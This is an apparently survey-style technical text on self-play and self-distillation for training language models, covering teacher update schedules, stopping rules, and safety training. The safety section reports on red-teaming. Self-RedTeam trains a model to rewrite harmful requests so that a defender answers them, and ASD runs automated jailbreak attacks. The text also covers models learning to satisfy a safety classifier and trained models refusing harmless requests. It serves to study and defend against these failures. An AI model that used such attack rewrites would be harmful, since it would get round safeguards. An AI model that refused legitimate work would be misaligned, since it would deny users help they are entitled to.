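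As the self-teacher's update rate increased, Qwen2.5-7B at first learned more and then less, with the best rate depending on the task. For chemistry and tool use, a frozen self-teacher was nearly the best. Updating the self-teacher helped much more on base-nine arithmetic, which contradicts the model's usual base ten. At an update rate of 25%, accuracy on every task was no better than before training. On Ministral 3 3B, the gain from updating the self-teacher was largest at a rate of 5%. In these runs the self-teacher wrote the training answers, so the best rates may differ for SDPO, where the student writes them.

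The self-teacher can also stay frozen for a while and then copy the student's weights all at once. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, tested such schedules by training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with SDPO's loss. When the teacher copied the student at every step, answers became far too long, reaching 16,908 tokens by step 14, and the researchers had to stop the run. The loop made answers too short in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so a self-teacher that follows the student closely can amplify drift in either direction.

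| How the self-teacher changes | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the student every 2 steps | 22.5% | – |
| Stays frozen | 69.7% | – |
| Moves 4% toward the student at each step | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Copies the student every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Copies the student only after passing three checks | – | 80.6% |

Copying the student into the self-teacher every 50 steps worked best in the short runs, and a test of only 100 steps would have favored this schedule, but in the longer run accuracy dropped to zero at step 189. Guo and colleagues explain that a scheduled copy can happen while the student is in a temporary bad phase. The self-teacher then keeps the student there, and no older version is left to pull it back.

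Guo and colleagues' own method allows a copy only if enough steps have passed since the last one, the average reward has risen, and the longest recent answers aren't unusually long compared with the average. It made three copies in 300 steps. They chose the thresholds from their chemistry runs, but with the same settings the method also had the best final scores of those they compared in biology, physics and tool use.

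The reward check tests the self-teacher against an outside measure of correctness, but only on the training questions. In Kim and colleagues' runs with few training problems, training scores rose while accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell. Every copy in such a run could pass the check unless the check also included problems from outside the training set.

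## Safety training with both: self-play red-teaming and adversarial self-distillation

Most language models refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but people can often alter a request so that the model answers it. Developers look for these failures by attacking their own models (red-teaming), then train the models to refuse the requests that got through. A fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, but self-play can produce new ones as the model improves. Self-distillation can supply the correct response, because the model's refusal of the plain request shows how it should respond to the altered one.

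### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one set of weights as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make the defender respond wrongly. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then labels the request and the answer as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the defender refused. Like SPC's error-inserting generator, the attacker is rewarded when another copy of the model makes a mistake.

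The main reward has two parts, one for the harmfulness of the answer and one for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

| Request | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
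| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the original request's intent, which keeps harmful and harmless requests balanced. Training compares each role's results only with other results from the same role, much as SPIRAL does. Liu and colleagues found this critical for learning from opposite rewards.

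### Why an equilibrium would be safe

The theory uses a simplified reward *r*, which is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. The attacker chooses requests *a* to lower the average reward, and the defender chooses answers *y* to raise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,y)\big].$$

Liu and colleagues prove by contradiction that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some request, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's average reward to −1, so the average at equilibrium couldn't be higher than that. But the defender could average at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

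The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each request, but a language model samples its answers. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that when answers are sampled, the guarantee covers only the average score. Under the table's scoring, a defender that refuses a harmful request half the time and answers it harmfully the other half averages zero, which the proof doesn't rule out. Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer is then safe, but this follows almost directly from the equilibrium's definition.

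Both results describe an equilibrium but do not show that training reaches one. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so harmful responses that a classifier fails to detect can still occur at the equilibrium.

### Results of the self-play game

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a version of Llama with its tendency to refuse removed. During training, they also fine-tuned the models on 30,000 answers that the initial model had written to ordinary prompts. They call these examples self-distilled, although the models train on written answers rather than another copy's probabilities.

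| Model | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests answered despite looking harmful | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
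| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 95% in successful attacks. This matches the result on an easier test of plainly worded requests, where Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Against an automated attacker that adapted over several turns, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

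A model trained against a classifier can learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming safer. To check for this, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the classifier Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard. WildGuard then classified the model's answers to 44.1% of the disguised requests as harmful, compared with 48.9% after training with WildGuard itself, so at least part of the improvement doesn't depend on one classifier's quirks.

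### Fixed opponents

The researchers also trained each role alone. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 29.8%. A fixed defender's weaknesses don't change, so once an attacker finds one, training puts little pressure on it to find others. In self-play, a successful tactic stops working once the defender learns to resist it.

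For the defender, the comparison was with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of requests. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Fixed requests, plus the model's own ordinary answers | 50.5% | 35.5% |
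| Self-play, plus the model's own ordinary answers | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer. Training on the model's own ordinary answers restored the quality of its conversation but made it somewhat less safe. The fixed requests used for comparison were the plainly worded ones that the attacker would otherwise have rewritten, so the comparison shows the value of training on rewritten requests but can't show how much it matters that the attacker keeps learning. Training a defender on a frozen attacker's rewrites would have separated these effects. Self-play also increased the number of training examples by half.

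### When the attacker refuses

When the attacker and defender share weights, behavior from one role can carry over to the other. As the attacker, the Llama model refused to write the attack in 25.3% of sampled cases, though it still improved as a defender. The Qwen models refused in about 0.1% of cases or fewer.

Wen and colleagues argue that the two roles also pull the shared weights in opposite directions, so they train two separate models. Because an untrained model often refused to play the attacker, they first fine-tuned the attacker on examples for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the reasoning.

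The conflict between the two roles' updates may be small. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that, in one 35-billion-parameter model, applying both updates to the same weights canceled an average of 0.9% of their combined squared size. The paper still gives each role its own small set of trainable weights, which removes direct interference between the updates. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one shared model for both roles, and an outside judge scores each answer from 1 to 5.

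### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Self-RedTeam gives the defender one reward for a whole answer. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, instead correct the answer token by token. In their method, ASD, the student receives a manipulated request *x̃* and writes an answer *y*. A frozen copy of the model receives the plain request *x*, followed by the student's answer so far, and supplies a probability for each possible next token. The loss is

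$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

This is on-policy self-distillation, as in SDPO, but here the privileged context is just the request without the manipulation.

Suppose the student has begun a harmful answer and assigns 90% probability to a token that continues it and 10% to one that turns back. The self-teacher, with the plain request in its prompt, assigns them 20% and 80%. The divergence at this position is about 1.15, and training makes the student more likely to turn back.

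Each round begins with about 228,000 automated attacks that try to elicit 100 harmful behaviors from the latest student. The researchers keep the manipulated requests that worked, and the student writes new answers to them during training. Only answers that a separate judge model scores as harmful contribute to the attack loss. At the end of the round, the student becomes the next round's self-teacher. For Qwen2.5-14B, the number of successful attacks fell from 5,784 in the first round to 11 in the fifth.

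Training on refusals alone could teach the model to refuse everything, so ASD adds an anchor term. It gives the student and self-teacher the same harmless prompt and uses the same kind of divergence to compare their probabilities along the student's answer. This term is zero at the start of a round, when the two copies have the same weights, and grows if the student drifts from the self-teacher. After one round of training, Llama-3-8B answered 75.6% of 250 safe test requests with the anchor and none without it.

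ASD is adversarial training because it searches for requests that make the current student fail. It is not self-play, since no copy of the model earns a reward for attacking, and both the attacks and the judge come from outside the model. The distillation part is the correction, which uses refusals from the model itself.

### What a fixed refusal leaves open

Earlier adversarial training mostly taught a model to write a prescribed refusal after each manipulated request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues study how such training affects an answer that has already started badly. They define the recovery probability *r*(*w*) as the chance that the model eventually refuses after beginning its answer with *w*.

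Training on a fixed refusal evaluates the model's probabilities only at positions along that refusal, not at positions that follow a harmful opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can therefore have identical training loss even if one always recovers from such an opening and the other never does. If the opening has a 0.1% chance of occurring, the models' overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them.

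The proof assumes that a model's probabilities at different positions can vary independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all of these probabilities, so training on one opening can change the model's behavior after another. The proposition shows that the loss leaves some behavior undetermined, but it doesn't show that a trained model will fail to recover.

ASD does evaluate harmful openings, because the student writes them. A second result bounds the difference between the two copies' recovery probabilities:

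$$\big|r_{\text{student}}(\tilde x,w)-r_{\text{teacher}}(x,w)\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2},$$

where *K*(*w*) is the KL divergence between their complete continuations after *w*. If *K* is 0.02 and the self-teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. If the self-teacher rarely recovers, the bound promises nothing useful. It also doesn't apply directly to the actual training, which averages the divergence over each answer, combines all but the self-teacher's 100 likeliest tokens, and skips answers judged harmless.

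### Fewer successful attacks, more needless refusals

The main comparison is with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on a wider range of generated requests and uses fixed target responses. A behavior counts as successfully attacked if any attempt by any of five attack methods produces a harmful answer.

| Model and training | Behaviors with a successful attack | Safe requests answered | MMLU |
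|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| With DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| With five rounds of ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| With DAT, then two rounds of ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| With DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| With seven rounds of ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

ASD's lead over DAT may be smaller than these results suggest. DAT's developers reported 18% for Qwen, not 44%, and nearly all of the difference comes from one attack method that worked much better in the new tests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also chose the version of Llama from the seventh round because it had the lowest attack rate on the test. After the ninth and tenth rounds, the rates were 14% and 16%. Each model had only one training run.

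The safe requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the trained models refused most of them. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on requests containing a word that can also have a violent meaning. In one answer, Qwen called stopping a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands for doing it. MMLU scores barely changed, so testing knowledge alone would not have revealed the increase in refusals.

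Supervised fine-tuning on the self-teacher's written answers had the same problem, but worse. After three rounds on Llama, attacks succeeded on only 2% of behaviors, but the model answered just 3.6% of the safe requests. This doesn't prove that matching probabilities is better, because the final ASD run also gave the self-teacher an extra instruction, and half of its anchor prompts were harmless requests that looked harmful.

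The two methods produced different behavior. In 100,000 sampled responses to plain harmful requests, the DAT version of Qwen wrote the same response 99.66% of the time, while the ASD version wrote 99,981 different responses. Compared with the original model, DAT also made other wordings of a refusal much less likely, and ASD made them slightly more likely.

### Recovering from a bad start

To measure recovery, the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let each model continue. DAT's version of Qwen almost always refused when given none of the answer, but with eight tokens it no longer refused directly. It mostly wrote repetitive or broken text instead, which is useless but not harmful. ASD's version refused or changed direction more often than DAT's at every length tested, although the gap narrowed as the supplied text grew longer.

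The result did not hold for Llama. After eight tokens, both versions gave harmful answers 9% of the time, and the DAT version refused explicitly in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for the ASD version. The theory explains how ASD can teach recovery, but these experiments show a clear advantage over DAT for only one of two models.

A self-teacher may itself be bad at recovering from the student's harmful opening, since that opening is in its context. *EOPSA* (2026), a study of a related method, reports that the self-teacher's guidance can collapse late in an answer that began badly.

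### Only as safe as the self-teacher

ASD can extend a refusal to new versions of a request, but the model must already refuse the original. Akhondzadeh and colleagues dropped any behavior for which the self-teacher answered the plain request harmfully, because training on it would teach the student to comply. For Llama, they added an instruction telling the self-teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

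Within this limit, ASD can turn occasional refusals into dependable ones. Across 1,000 sampled responses to each plain request, the original Qwen model gave at least one harmful answer for 29% of the behaviors, compared with 1% after ASD.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how much the self-teacher's prompt matters. In their method, OPSA, the student and self-teacher copies of the model receive the same request, but only the self-teacher's prompt includes safety guidance. Before training, they calculate the teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the guidance turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They tested three prompts on each of three models, with flip rates from 9% to 78%. For every model, prompts with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful answers after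 training. Three prompts per model is a small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if the student learns only what the guidance can already bring out.

### TeachBack: training the teacher too

ASD and OPSA keep the self-teacher's weights fixed while the student learns. In *TeachBack*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) train both roles, using shared weights. They aim to stop a solution in the prompt from making the self-teacher less likely to express doubt and check its work.

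The self-teacher's prompt contains the last half of a reference solution, described as incomplete working notes, and an instruction to solve the problem from the beginning. Both roles write an answer, *y*<sub>S</sub> for the student and *y*<sub>T</sub> for the self-teacher. Each answer's score under a prompt *c* is its average log-ratio per token between the current model and the initial one:

$$A_c(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid c)}{\pi_0(y\mid c)}.$$

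Two preference losses, similar to DPO's, then pull in opposite directions:

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(\beta[A_S(y_T)-A_S(y_S)]\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\beta[A_T(y_S)-A_T(y_T)]\big).$$

The model learns to favor the self-teacher's answer when the prompt contains only the problem, and the student's answer when the prompt also contains the notes. The second loss, which applies when the notes are present, is meant to make the self-teacher explore and check its work as the student does, while the notes keep it accurate.

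TeachBack raised the average score on three math contests from 53.2 to 57.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 75.4 to 77.6 for the 4B model and from 77.4 to 79.9 for the 8B model. OPSD, which leaves the self-teacher fixed, reached 52.4, 76.0 and 77.6. During training, the self-teacher's answers grew from about 3,000 tokens to 4,900, with more backtracking and less text copied from the notes.

A separate experiment with the smallest model varied λ. The final math average was 45.4 when only the student's loss counted, 47.5 with λ = 0.25, and 54.0 with λ = 0.75. It was also 54.0 when only the self-teacher's loss counted, so the student scored as high without direct training on the self-teacher's answers. The untrained model scored 53.2 in the main comparison, which suggests that in this experiment, training the self-teacher mostly prevented the damage that one-way training caused.

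Ji and colleagues tested TeachBack only on mathematics and logic puzzles. Applying its second loss to ASD unchanged would be dangerous. The loss favors the student's answer because the student produced it, whether or not it is right, and under attack the student's answer is often the harmful one. In those cases, the loss would train the self-teacher to comply with the plain request, removing the refusals that ASD depends on.

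## Where self-play and self-distillation meet and part

Self-play and self-distillation both train a model with a second copy of itself, but they give that copy different work.

| Method | Second copy's job | What differs between the copies | Outside information | Where training should come to rest | Failure observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Opponent whose answers the model learns to reject | Weights | The dataset's answers | When the model's answers are distributed like the dataset's | Scores fell in later rounds |
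| SPPO | Opponent in a preference contest | Only the sampled answers | A preference model trained on human choices | At an equilibrium under the preference model | Math accuracy slipped in the third round |
| SPIRAL | Opponent in a game | Role | The rules of the game | At an equilibrium of the game | Written reasoning disappeared without role baselines |
| Self-rewarding | Judge | Role | Human-ranked examples | When the judge scores all answers alike | Longer answers, lower math accuracy |
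| Absolute Zero | Proposer | Role | Python | When the solver always or never succeeds on each task | Some proposers reused old programs |
| SGS | Proposer | Weights and role | Lean and human-written targets | As for Absolute Zero | Useless, convoluted theorems without the guide |
| R-Zero | Proposer | Weights and role | Almost none | When the solver's answers all agree | Pseudo-labels, then scores, got worse |
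| SDPO | Self-teacher | Context | Test results and error messages | When the student matches the self-teacher | Breakdown when the teacher used the latest weights |
| Self-RedTeam | Attacker | Role | Starting requests and a classifier | At an equilibrium with safe answers | More refusals of harmless requests |
| ASD | Self-teacher | Context | Automated attacks and a judge | When manipulated and plain requests get the same response | Many more refusals of harmless requests |

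The resting points for SPIN, SPPO and Self-RedTeam come from proofs whose assumptions real training doesn't fully meet. The others are inferred from each method's loss or reward. Training can also come to rest in a bad state, as when R-Zero's solver gives the same wrong answer every time.

Most self-play methods receive outside information as a judgment of what the model's copies produce, whereas self-distillation puts it in one copy's prompt, for example as an error message.

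### One ratio, two uses

SPIN and SDPO both score text by comparing the probabilities that two copies give it. Chen and colleagues score a whole answer by comparing new weights with old ones. Hübotter and colleagues score a single token by comparing a prompt that contains the feedback *f* with one that doesn't:

$$\text{SPIN: }\;\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\qquad\text{SDPO: }\;\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

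Training changes the numerator of SPIN's ratio and the denominator of SDPO's. At the start of a SPIN round, the model being trained and its opponent have the same weights, so every answer has a log-ratio of 0, and only the dataset determines which answers become more likely. If training raises an answer's probability from 10% to 20%, its log-ratio rises from 0 to 0.69. It returns to 0 when the new model becomes the next opponent.

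In SDPO, the log-ratio is nonzero before any training because only the self-teacher has the feedback. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the self-teacher gives it 20%, the log-ratio starts at 0.69 and falls to 0 as the student's probability approaches the self-teacher's. SDPO therefore moves the model closer to its other copy, whereas SPIN moves it away.

That contrast is inferred from the two formulas, but the self-distillation half has a published derivation. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem as SPIN, so its reward is a similar log-ratio of the best next model's probability to the current model's. SPIN has to find the best next model by training. The paper's method, SDFT, relies on the assumption that the current model already behaves much like the best next model when its prompt contains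 an expert demonstration. The model with that prompt is the self-teacher, and substituting it for the best next model gives a log-ratio like SDPO's. The paper shows that training on this reward has the same expected gradient as reducing the KL divergence from student to self-teacher. The derivation does not cover SPIN, so the connection between the two methods remains an inference.

The test of this assumption used a task that requires choosing the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. Its reasoning was sound in all 50 answers examined. The self-teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. A perfect score is less impressive when the prompt contains an expert's answer, and the assumption would be weaker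 for demonstrations that a model can't follow.

### To be surpassed or to be matched

In self-play the model learns to surpass its opponent, whereas in self-distillation it learns to match a self-teacher. This distinction is an inference, but it fits several earlier experimental results.

An opponent stops being useful once the model beats it every time, so most self-play methods keep replacing it. SPIRAL, for example, updates both players at every step. A self-teacher can remain useful with frozen weights because its advantage comes from the extra information in its prompt. Updating the self-teacher at every step made SDPO break down. A model can learn to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, but it copies the weaknesses of a self-teacher, as happened when students stopped expressing doubt.

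A method can use the log-ratio without making the student match the self-teacher. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes one such method, RLSD, in which a verifier's reward determines whether the tokens in an answer become more or less likely, and the log-ratio determines only by how much. The paper itself proposes reversing the self-teacher's signal to encourage exploration.

Matching can also make a model's answers less varied, even when every demonstration is correct. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies a self-teacher whose demonstrations are sampled correct solutions. With a KL penalty of strength β for leaving the original model π<sub>0</sub>, the best student is

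$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right),$$

where *d* is a demonstration. This has the same form as the opponent's best reply in SPIN, with an average log-ratio as the score. Two correct answers keep their relative probabilities only if the demonstrations raise both equally.

Suppose a model uses one correct method in 20% of its answers and another in 10%, and its own correct answers serve as the demonstrations. If each demonstration makes the method it uses four times as likely and doesn't affect the other, the first method gains more because it appears in two-thirds of the demonstrations. With β = 0, the ratio of the first method to the second rises from 2 to about 3.2.

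### An opponent and a teacher in one loop

The two approaches can also work together. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions with a search engine. The proposer starts from an answer and looks up facts to build a question that leads back to it. For example, it might start with a river, find a town on it, find a novelist born there, and then ask which river flows through the novelist's birthplace.

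A proposer–solver loop normally keeps only the question and answer. π-Play also keeps the record of the proposer's searches and puts it in a self-teacher's prompt. The student's objective combines the two kinds of training:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\text{answer is right})\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{self-teacher}\big).$$

The proposer's difficulty reward works much like Absolute Zero's, and the self-teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

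Self-distillation otherwise needs someone to supply the privileged context, but in π-Play the proposer produces it while writing the question. Across seven sets of questions, π-Play's average accuracy with three Qwen3 models was 35.7%, 39.6% and 40.0%, compared with 35.2%, 38.0% and 39.3% for the best earlier self-play methods. These gains are small, but Zhang and colleagues also report that the model improved two to three times as efficiently as in conventional self-play. New facts still come from the search engine, and the self-teacher helps the student make more use of what the proposer found.

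### How self-play can turn into self-distillation

Self-play can also become self-distillation without anyone intending it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives an exact case. If a model's only reward is its own log-probability for an answer, then maximizing that reward with a KL penalty of strength β is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence to

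$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac1\beta.$$

This target is a sharper version of the model itself, in which likely answers are even more likely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, argue that other self-play loops drift into something similar when their data stops changing. To detect this, they measure what they call learnable information gain. They train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers and calculate how badly it predicts the new round's text, as an average negative log-probability per token. They then subtract the same measure for the previous round's text. If the small model has learned the previous round's distribution exactly, the gain is

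$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}),$$

where *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distribution of text in round *t* and *H* is its entropy.

If a loop's questions go from 90% algebra and 10% geometry to an even split, the divergence is 0.51 and the entropy rises by 0.37, for a gain of 0.88. If they go from an even split to 90% algebra, the divergence is 0.37, but the entropy falls by the same amount and the gain is zero. The measure therefore counts added variety as a gain but can be zero when a change makes the data narrower. Random text can also produce a large gain because it is hard to predict, even though a model can learn little from it.

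### Fifteen rounds of training

Wang and colleagues ran a loop for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, a set of competition problems. They describe the loop as R-Zero but label it "Vanilla" in their tables. According to their appendix, they built it themselves and checked its answers against the correct ones, whereas R-Zero uses a majority vote.

The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4. The paper puts the start of the decline at round 9, although accuracy had already fallen by round 8. Four common warning signs, including reward variance and the variety of the model's wording, fluctuated without signaling the decline.

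| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one attempt | 41.6% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | 73.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| Different correct solutions per problem | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

Wang and colleagues explain the decline with a proposition about training after the gain has reached zero. If the small model predicts the new text at least as well as the old, most of the new text probably resembles what the main model has already learned to produce. Fine-tuning on it then mainly raises the probability of outputs that were already likely.

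Training on unfiltered samples from the model would have no effect on average, because the expected gradient is zero. But Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens, and discarded some of the answers. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At this temperature, the first answer makes up 88% of the samples. If the model learns to match those proportions exactly, that share rises to 94% in the next round.

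This is self-distillation without the privileged context that SDPO's self-teacher has. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Mobahi and colleagues that repeated self-distillation increasingly restricts the solutions a model can represent.

The proposition is only approximate, and an average can hide a few examples that are new. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning, but the main experiments used GRPO. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to answers with positive advantages, but not to those with negative ones. The proposition predicts the loss of different correct solutions, though a growing bias shared across problems could also cause it.

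### What the stopping rule achieved

The stopping rule ends training after two consecutive rounds in which the gain is below a tenth of its first-round value. Wang and colleagues applied it to six loops, including STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on those of its own solutions that reach the right answer. The round of each selected model is in parentheses.

| Loop | Accuracy after round 15 | Model selected by the rule | Best model |
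|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) |
| STaR | 36.4% | 44.9% (6) | 45.4% (9) |
| SPIN | 37.4% | 46.6% (6) | 47.6% (7) |
| Absolute Zero | 41.6% | 47.2% (7) | 48.3% (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.3% | 47.9% (8) | 48.7% (9) |
| R-Diverse | 45.5% | 48.4% (7) | 49.9% (8) |
| Average | 39.0% | 46.3% | 47.2% |

The rule avoided most of the decline without using any test problems. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved worked slightly better, with an average of 47.0%, but it requires knowing the correct answers. The rule depends on a suitable small model. When Wang and colleagues switched a loop from mathematics to programming but kept the small model trained on mathematics, the warning came two rounds after accuracy peaked.

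All six loops declined, including SPIN, which in theory should settle at the distribution of its data. R-Diverse improved throughout its original five-round experiment but got worse here after round 8. All the runs except Vanilla used the same answer checking and amount of sampling, so they may not show every method's best performance.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a closed loop cannot gain information about an ability it is meant to acquire. Each round processes only what the model already contains, plus random noise, and processing can't add information about anything else. But the proof doesn't apply to a loop that checks answers against correct ones. It therefore can't explain why the model in the Vanilla loop became less accurate, because that loop received outside information in every round.

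### Information that computation can expose

A limit on information is also different from a limit on ability. The rules of Go determine the best move in any position, but finding it takes a great deal of computation. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their account of self-play in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can create such a problem with little computation, and the solver may learn something by working on it, even though the multiplication added no information in the usual sense.

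Their measure of learnable information, epiplexity, comes from finding the model *P* that gives the shortest total description of some data *X* within a computing budget:

$$\min_P\;\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of the code needed for whatever the model can't predict. Epiplexity is the first term for the best model. Random text has low epiplexity because an elaborate model predicts it no better than a simple one, so epiplexity avoids a weakness of Wang and colleagues' gain.

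Liu and colleagues estimated epiplexity in a self-play loop that used Absolute Zero's three task types. The estimates fluctuated sharply between rounds instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became less varied. The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not yet widely validated.

Both groups recommend adding outside material when a loop runs short of useful data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the proposer search for documents related to the solver's mistakes. Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those the model got wrong, which raised the model's average score on seven math tests from 53.55 to 55.67.

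### Is it self-play?

In slides for ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues call proposer–solver training "Not Real Self-Play". They object that it is not a zero-sum game, has no Nash equilibrium, and is more like curriculum learning, in which tasks are matched to the learner's current ability. They call it a "self-synthetic data stream" instead, because the model creates both its training data and its feedback. Their paper, however, calls proposer–solver training self-play.

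Whether the game is zero-sum depends on the method. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a minimax game, in which a challenger tries to minimize the score that a solver tries to maximize. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so with a grounded solver the two average rewards add up to 1. The same is true of Absolute Zero, except when the solver fails every attempt and both get nothing.

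The objection fits R-Zero better, because its challenger and solver can both gain from the same change. If agreement among the solver's answers rises from 30% to 50%, the challenger's reward rises from 0.6 to 1 and the solver's average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

The objection about equilibria is harder to interpret. A game with a finite number of players and moves always has a Nash equilibrium if players can choose their moves at random. Liu and colleagues may mean that these loops aren't designed to reach one.

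History also offers a reason to keep the name. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces its proposer and solver to asymmetric self-play, a method OpenAI used for robots in 2021, in which one agent set tasks and earned a reward when another failed them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) defines self-play more broadly, as learning from a curriculum that a system creates for itself without human supervision, and cites work on Go as an example. Under that definition, curriculum learning is part of self-play rather than an alternative to it.

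The term "self-play" can still mislead readers into expecting the guarantees of a two-player zero-sum game. A solver that can handle every task its own proposer writes may fail at tasks from other sources.
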